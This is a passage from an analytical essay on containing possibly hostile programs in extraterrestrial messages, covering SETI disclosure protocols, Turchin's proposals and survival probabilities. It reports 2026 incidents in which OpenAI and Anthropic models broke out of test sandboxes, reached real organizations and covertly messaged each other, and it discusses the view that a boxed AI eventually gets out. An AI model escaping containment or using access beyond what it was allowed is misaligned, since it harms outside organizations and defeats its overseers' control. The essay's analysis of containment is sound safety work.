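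According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, which gives the most precise figures, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access and found that six, or about one in 23,500, had affected real organizations. This rate indicates how often a model that might have reached the internet entered an organization's systems during a test of attacking skills. It does not measure how often models escape containment or how well a working barrier would hold.

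The delay in detection is at least as informative as the rate. The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic didn't begin its review until 23 July. It suspended its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified all three incidents by the next. Evidence of the first had been in its records for about three months. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* adds that two of the three victims hadn't noticed anything.

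Checking for a live connection is much easier than finding an unknown fault. Before each run, a small program inside the isolated machine can try to contact an outside address, and the run goes ahead only if every attempt fails. If the machine has no network hardware, the team can confirm that by visual inspection.

### Which failures a decoding laboratory could prevent

The table sorts the cases by what went wrong and gives the precaution that seems most relevant to a decoder. Some cases appear twice because more than one thing failed.

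| Kind of failure | Cases | Precaution for a decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier missing or misconfigured | Apollo capsules vented and opened at sea; Anthropic's tests left online | Test for outside connections before every run, and include transport in the plan |
| Permitted path used | Messages between OpenAI's agents through the package store | Load all software beforehand and share no service between experiments |
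| Barrier broken | Gloves and autoclave in Houston; escapes from browsers and virtual machines; OpenAI's package store | Use layers that fail for different reasons, and stop when one of them fails |
| Person carried something across | Stuxnet; drives carrying the malware in ESET's review; staff who fled the Apollo 12 spill | Use write-once media, and decide beforehand who may leave after an accident |

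The OpenAI and Anthropic tests that went wrong in 2026 were not air-gapped. The models ran on networked computers, with software controls that were supposed to keep them off the internet. A computer with no network connection would have prevented both companies' incidents, including the one that involved previously unknown faults, though it would not have protected against a contaminated memory stick. The incidents therefore support physical isolation more than they count against it, and they are a strong argument against relying on a sandbox that keeps one link to the outside for convenience.

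Several of the failures happened before or after the strongest barrier. NASA put most of its effort into the building in Houston, but containment failed on the way there. The operators of air-gapped networks disconnected their machines but still had to move files in and out. For a signal, the equivalent weak points would be the observatory's computers, which receive the recording before anyone decides to isolate it, and the machine on which people read the results.

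### What nobody has counted

Nobody can work out from these cases how often containment fails. An isolated network that has run without incident for 20 years doesn't make the news, and its owners may prefer to keep its existence secret. Many failures also stay hidden. Spies try to avoid detection, and Anthropic might not have looked for its incidents if OpenAI hadn't announced one first.

The number of attempts is also unknown. ESET's 17 sets of malware over 15 years could be 17 out of 20 that attackers tried to build, or 17 out of 2,000. The AI cases are recent and few, and Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern".

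Those cases also come from conditions that make trouble more likely. The models were doing tests that required them to attack computers, and OpenAI's models lacked their usual safeguards. When OpenAI later ran its model with the instructions and surrounding software of its public product, the model's tendency to attack the test's infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. A decoder with ordinary safeguards and no training in attacks might cause much less trouble, but that may not hold if it had to write and run programs for weeks on an unsolvable problem.

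None of these systems was decoding an unknown signal, and every program they ran was written by people or AI models on Earth. Stuxnet's developers knew which equipment they wanted to damage. OpenAI's agents recognized the software around them because they had learned about it in training. An alien program would start without that knowledge, so it would probably find it harder to get out than these incidents suggest, at least at first. The incidents are a much better guide to what an AI decoder might do.

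A laboratory could produce some evidence of its own by attacking its containment before the system receives the signal. NASA's rehearsals exposed most of the weaknesses that later caused trouble, although managers didn't leave enough time to fix them. One adviser, the chemist John Hodge, wanted to test the Houston laboratory with the bacterium that causes Q fever. NASA refused because a leak could have made thousands of its employees ill just before the landing.

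A test with a file of random digits would carry no such risk, and the file can leave a computer as easily as a dangerous program can. The team could put the file on the isolated machine, give a capable AI agent a week to get it out, and have people watch every channel they know of. If the file gets out, the team has found a fault it can repair. Otherwise, the team knows only that this agent failed that week, and it would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the equipment or a better agent became available. OpenAI has begun to use its models in a similar way, to attack its own isolation continuously.

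## Publishing, withholding or destroying the message

Even perfect isolation of the decoder contains only the laboratory's own copy of the signal. If the signal repeats, other people can record it, and they may take no precautions.

### Copies that nobody controls

Hippke and Learned thought people might contain or even destroy a message that arrived once at a single telescope. They considered containment impossible if a message kept arriving and amateurs could receive it. Turchin expected a hostile sender to repeat its message, because repetition is the simplest way to overcome noise. He added that someone with a private dish one to three metres across might be able to download it, depending on the signal's power.

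A dish collects radio waves in proportion to its area, so a 3-metre dish collects about a ten-thousandth of what the 305-metre dish at Arecibo did. A signal that Arecibo could barely have read would have to be about 10,000 times stronger for the small dish to read it at the same speed. Hobbyists could therefore record a strong signal, but only large observatories, and governments and companies with similar equipment, could record a faint one. Garrett pointed out that some large companies already have their own receivers, computing power and AI, and have no obligation to disclose what they find.

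Suppose 1,000 groups have a message program and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of running it. If they decide independently, the chance that none runs it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, so the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. With 10,000 groups, the chance that at least one does is more than 99.99 per cent. To reduce this chance to 1 per cent for 1,000 groups, each group's chance of running the program would have to be 1 in 100,000.

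Both inputs are invented, and real groups would not be equally cautious. Differences between independent groups raise the chance that at least one runs the program, even if the average stays the same. If 999 groups would never run it and one certainly will, the average chance is still 0.1 per cent, but the total is 100 per cent. Groups that heed the same warning might all hold back, which would lower the total, while rivalry would raise it. Turchin argued that if the message promised great power, no country could trust another's assurance that it would not run the program.

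### What the SETI principles ask for

The main rules on disclosure come from the International Academy of Astronautics, an independent organization. Under its *Declaration of Principles Concerning Activities Following the Detection of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1989), a discoverer should first have other observatories check the finding, then announce it "promptly, openly, and widely". The 1989 version also provided for an international committee to advise on releasing information to the public. The committee could have recommended withholding information, but the text doesn't mention that possibility.

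The Academy's SETI group adopted a shorter version in Prague in September 2010, reproduced in the SETI Institute's *Protocols for an ETI Signal Detection*. Work on another revision began in 2022. *A new version of the SETI protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2026) reports that the SETI committee approved the new text in a vote held in December 2025 and January 2026, and that the Academy's trustees then adopted it. The Academy's final text, *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), is dated 1 June.

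| | 1989 | 2010 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | Store permanently and make available to scientists | Store permanently and make available to scientists | Store securely in at least two places, in a form scientists can use |
| Content of the message | Give recorded information to a list of international bodies | Include any detected content in a public report | Include any detected content in a peer-reviewed public report |
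| Replies | None before international consultations | None without first seeking the consent of a body such as the United Nations | None until consultations through the United Nations and similar bodies have reached an outcome |
| Harmful content | No provision | No provision | No provision |

The 2026 text contains no instruction to isolate a decoder, review a message before publishing it, or leave any programs in it alone. A discoverer who followed the text would publish a program found in a message along with everything else. Under the text, researchers should use best practices for the "safe, reliable, and resilient handling of data" and protect the evidence with "precautionary protocols", which it doesn't define. Both phrases seem intended to protect the data from loss or interference, because the first comes in a passage about archiving and the second follows a reference to tamper-proof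 records.

*SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) includes the full draft of 25 September 2025, which has the same wording on all these points. The later changes were small. For example, the discoverers' "privilege but not the obligation" to make the first announcement became an "opportunity", and the final version adds a request that researchers work with ethicists on standards for handling evidence.

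The lack of a clause on harmful content doesn't mean that researchers considered one and rejected it. The International Academy of Astronautics (2026) stated in a press release that more than 350 researchers and practitioners were involved in the update. But Garrett and colleagues reported that in the widest consultation, more than 350 people were invited to comment on the August 2025 draft and 30 responded.

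The principles are also voluntary. Astronomy's *The real disclosure day* (2026) reported that no institution, government or individual "gets to reply" without international consultation, but the Academy can't stop anyone from replying. In an interview for *New SETI Protocols* (Cooper, 2025), Garrett acknowledged that "We can't enforce anything". He also expects that the discoverer will probably be an astronomer looking for something else, who may never have read the principles.

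### Garrett's view of the risk

Garrett, who chairs the Academy's SETI committee, considers the danger more serious than the text implies. "I think the concern is legitimate," he told Cooper in January 2026. He distinguished a plain tone, which carries no information, from a modulated signal, which does. He thought there would probably always be a risk of a program making an outside connection, even under quarantine.

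He also suggested that the rules on archiving reduce the risk indirectly, which is hard to accept for a message program. A secure archive protects a recording from damage, but the principles ask for at least two that scientists can use, which would help more groups obtain the program.

In his October 2026 paper, Garrett proposed supplementary guidance on signals with recoverable content. He favours careful stewardship of such a signal over refusing to read it, and considers human error a more immediate danger than a hostile sender. People might misunderstand harmless information, act on a wrong translation, or run instructions they don't understand. Because access to the data will usually be impossible to control, he thinks the practical task is to recognize and manage the moment when a signal turns out to have content.

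That moment may come long after the announcement. Astronomers might find a plain tone, publish its position and frequency so that others can confirm it, and detect nothing else for months. More sensitive observations might then reveal a fainter, broader signal beside the tone. By then, every interested observatory would know where to point its telescope, so a rule that keeps dangerous messages secret would take effect too late.

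### A rehearsal in public

A Sign in Space, a project led by the artist Daniela de Paulis, gives some idea of what would happen to an openly published message. On 24 May 2023, a European spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted an invented message, and the organizers put the recordings online. According to Garrett, thousands of people worked on them. About a year later, an American father and daughter found the picture in the message after running computer simulations on the data for days.

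During that year, the message was public, but nobody outside the project knew what it contained. A discoverer who wanted to check the contents of a real message before publishing it might have to keep it secret for at least as long, with far fewer people working on it. But publishing it also meant that private individuals ran their own programs on the data, on their own computers, without supervision. This was an advantage with a harmless picture, but if the message had been a program, any of them could have run it.

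The exercise also produced problems unrelated to hostile senders. Garrett noted that such a message may have more than one coherent interpretation, and that the data attracted commercial interest, which the organizers took steps to pre-empt.

The participants knew that people had written the message, so they had no reason to fear it and little reason to hide their results. A company that thought a real message contained a valuable design might join the public discussion, learn from it and keep its own solution private. The rehearsal is therefore much better evidence of how quickly people can decode a message together than of how they would treat a valuable or dangerous one.

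### Turchin's alternatives

Turchin wanted the Academy to change its principles. He proposed keeping the message secret, forbidding people to run its programs, jamming the signal, and postponing the search.

Under the rule on secrecy, only the discoverers and a small group of trustees would know where the signal came from. They would not publish the full message, give it to other institutions or store it on a computer with an internet connection. If this worked, it could considerably reduce the risk that somebody runs the program. With 10 groups instead of 1,000, each with the same 0.1 per cent chance of running it, that risk falls from 63 to 1 per cent.

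However, the information that needs protecting is very small. The whole sky covers about 150 million square arcminutes, so 28 bits can specify a position to within one square arcminute. Another 34 bits can specify a frequency up to 10 gigahertz to the nearest hertz. Anyone who remembers these 62 bits can tell others how to download the entire message. The discoverers also can't confirm the signal without giving the same details to another observatory.

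Past discoveries and possible signals have been hard to keep secret. Cooper described a possible signal from 1997 that reached the press within 24 hours, before astronomers traced it to a spacecraft that observes the Sun. The *Guardian* reported on BLC-1, a candidate signal that turned out to be interference, before any peer-reviewed analysis appeared. Garrett mentioned BLC-1 and the first detection of gravitational waves to Cooper (2026), in *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI, deepfakes*, as examples of how hard it is to keep a discovery within even a small group. Turchin thought the existence of a message would be the most important thing to keep secret, because others would search for the message if they heard about it.

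Secrecy would also prevent outsiders from pointing out a false translation or exposing a forgery, and a government might use the rule to keep valuable content for itself. In a published dispute that Garrett summarized, Wisian and Traphagan argued that states might seek a monopoly on communication with the sender, and recommended better security at SETI facilities. Wright, Haramia and Swiney replied that such a monopoly is unlikely and that sharing data offers better protection than secrecy. Their argument about monopoly is strong, since many independent copies make one impossible, but it doesn't address the case where the message contains a program and having many copies is the problem.

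Turchin's rule against running programs would also forbid people to follow any instructions in a message or build any machine it describes. Unlike secrecy, the rule would allow the message to be published. It would be impossible to enforce on private computers, and Turchin expected at least one person to break it out of curiosity. Read literally, it would forbid even a simple unpacking program that only produces a picture. But the rule could be useful even if some people ignored it. If it reduced each group's chance of running the program from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 groups would run it would fall from 63 to about 10 per cent.

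If a message were found to be dangerous, a special satellite would jam it by transmitting interference on its frequency, and an international agreement would forbid people to download the message again, post it or own equipment that could receive it. A geostationary satellite can cover only about 42 per cent of the Earth's surface, so nearly complete coverage would take at least three. The interference would have to be strong, because large dishes are much less sensitive to signals from outside the small patch of sky they are pointing at. Jamming would not stop laser signals or affect existing recordings, and it would reveal the frequency. Under all three versions of the SETI principles, the frequency should instead receive international protection from interference.

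Turchin thought the best protection would be to postpone the search until humans had built their own superintelligent AI, which could check messages as an antivirus program checks files. He expected this to take a few decades at most. Alexander Panov, who discussed the idea with him, thought a postponement would fail and that a single controlled international programme would have a better chance of enforcing strict rules. Turchin conceded that enthusiasts were unlikely to stop searching. He also acknowledged that an AI from Earth might fall victim to an alien one that had been developing for millions of years.

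A ban on searching would not prevent discoveries either, if Garrett is right that the discoverer will probably be looking for something else. Postponing the running of a program that has already been received is much easier. A laboratory with a recording can read the pictures and text now and return to the program in ten years, when people may have better tools for examining it. But other groups with copies may not wait, and that fear gives the laboratory a strong reason to hurry.

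### Would hostile messages outnumber harmless ones?

Turchin's case for these measures depends partly on how many messages are hostile. He argued that many could be hostile even if nearly all civilizations are peaceful, because a program that takes over a civilization in order to spread would put most of that civilization's resources into transmitting copies of itself. He estimated that Earth spends less than a million dollars on sending deliberate messages, about a hundred-millionth of its resources, and concluded that an infected civilization would send around ten million times as many signals as a healthy one. A single infected civilization among ten million healthy ones would then produce half of all messages.

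If there are f infected civilizations for every healthy one, and each infected civilization sends R times as many messages as a healthy one, there are f × R hostile messages for every harmless one. Hostile messages are therefore in the majority if f × R is greater than 1. With Turchin's figures, f is 1 in 10 million and R is 10 million, so f × R is exactly 1. If infected civilizations are 100 times rarer, only about 1 per cent of messages are hostile.

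The estimate of Earth's spending is roughly right as a share of the world's annual output, about $100 trillion. A civilization that spent all its output on transmission would outspend Earth by a factor of 100 million, so one that outspent Earth by a factor of ten million would be spending a tenth of its output.

The weaker assumption is that other healthy civilizations transmit as little as Earth does. The calculation depends on their average effort, which a few enthusiasts can raise greatly. Suppose one healthy civilization in a thousand spends 1 per cent of its resources on a library for its neighbours. The average is then about 1,000 times Earth's level, and R falls from ten million to 10,000. Most messages would then be hostile only if at least one civilization in about 10,000 were infected. Nobody knows whether either generous or infected civilizations exist.

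An infected civilization that put its effort into one powerful transmitter could have an even greater advantage than Turchin claimed. A transmitter ten million times as powerful can be heard about 3,000 times as far away, because a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. If civilizations are spread evenly through space, about 30 billion times as many would be within range.

But powerful transmitters should be the easiest to find. Turchin wrote that competition between hostile programs would favour stronger signals, and that people might then see many of them from different sources. He acknowledged that this isn't happening. Searches have covered only a small part of the possible frequencies and directions, so their failure doesn't rule out hostile signals, but it is stronger evidence against many very loud transmitters than against a few quiet ones.

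Turchin's argument also requires f to be above zero, which means that at least one hostile program must have worked on a civilization its author had never seen, using the lessons, bait and computer design that Turchin imagined. If such programs existed, the selection effect would be real, and it is a good reason not to judge a message by what most civilizations are like. But it gives no reliable estimate of the share of messages that are hostile, because f is unknown and R is based on one planet's spending.

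### When running the program would pay

Turchin also described a situation in which people should run the program. Suppose that 99 per cent of civilizations at Earth's stage die out, so humanity has a 1 per cent chance of survival. A message arrives with a program that has a 50 per cent chance of saving humanity and will otherwise destroy it. Running it raises the chance of survival from 1 to 50 per cent.

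Let s be the chance of surviving without the program and b the chance that the program is benign. If a benign program guarantees survival and a hostile one guarantees extinction, running it improves the chance of survival only if b is greater than s. If people had a 90 per cent chance of surviving without the program, they would need to be more than 90 per cent sure that it was benign.

Turchin's example therefore depends on a very pessimistic view of humanity's prospects. It is also hard to reconcile with his selection argument, because b would be below 50 per cent if hostile messages outnumbered harmless ones. A promise of help would do little to raise b, since hostile and friendly senders could both make it.

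He did give a reason why finding a hostile message might support the pessimistic case. Hostile signals can spread only if many civilizations can receive them but are not yet powerful themselves. He thought the most likely explanation would be that most civilizations die out before they become powerful. Discovering a hostile message would then be evidence that s is low. It would also mean that b was close to zero for that message, so running it still wouldn't help.

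The table shows the chance of survival under four policies, using the same simple assumptions. Under the sharing policies, each group has a 0.1 per cent chance of running the program. Without sharing, nobody else has a copy.

| Policy | s = 90%, b = 50% | s = 1%, b = 50% | s = 90%, b = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the program | 50% | 50% | 99% |
| Publish to 1,000 groups | 65% | 32% | 96% |
| Share with 10 groups | 90% | 1.5% | 90% |
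| Destroy the only copy | 90% | 1% | 90% |

When humanity's prospects are good and the program is as likely to be hostile as benign, wide publication is nearly as bad as running the program on purpose. If the prospects are terrible or the program is almost certainly benign, secrecy and destruction are the worst choices. Much of the disagreement about policy may therefore come from different estimates of s and b, which nobody can measure. The table also counts only survival, leaving out knowledge, medicine and any other benefits a friendly message might bring, as well as the value of having outsiders check a translation.

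Isolation changes the calculation even if it is imperfect. Suppose that containment has a chance c of holding against a hostile program, in which case people are no worse off than before, and that the help from a benign program still gets through. Running the program now pays if

b > s(1 − c) / (1 − cs)

With s at 90 per cent and no containment, b has to exceed 90 per cent. That threshold falls to 47 per cent if containment holds nine times out of ten, and to about 8 per cent if it holds 99 times out of 100. This is a good argument for isolating the decoder, although the figures overstate the benefit. Restrictions strong enough to hold a hostile program may also block the help from a benign one, and containment in one laboratory does not stop another group from running the same program on an ordinary computer.

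### Destroying the message

Hippke and Learned concluded that avoiding all risk would require destroying any complex message, meaning anything beyond plain text or easily printed images. Anyone who keeps such a message has to accept some risk, because nobody can assess the technical dangers beforehand. This conclusion follows from their view that decontamination is never certain and the argument that a boxed AI eventually gets out.

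The advice to destroy a message works only if there is one copy. If the signal repeats, others can still record and study it, perhaps less carefully than the laboratory that deleted its recording. Deleting the recording also destroys evidence that the laboratory should preserve under the SETI principles. Even if there is only one copy, destroying it means people can't reconsider if they later learn more about the program or their own need for help. Keeping the recording under guard without running the program gives nearly the same protection in the meantime, as long as the recording stays secure.

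Hippke and Learned preferred reading the message to destroying it. They thought the first message might well come from a friendly civilization and that joining a galactic network could bring considerable benefits, but they gave no figures for the risk or the benefit. Their advice also leaves open whether to run any program in the message, because people can read the plain parts without doing so.

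They were firmer about what people should send. Any message from Earth should consist of simple pictures, music or a plain-text encyclopedia, with no code and nothing that requires an advanced computer. If friendly senders elsewhere reason the same way, a message that can only be read by running a large program is somewhat more likely to come from a careless or hostile sender. McConnell, however, expected friendly senders to include programs. A friendly sender could satisfy both views by starting with pictures that need no program and leaving the compressed material for later.
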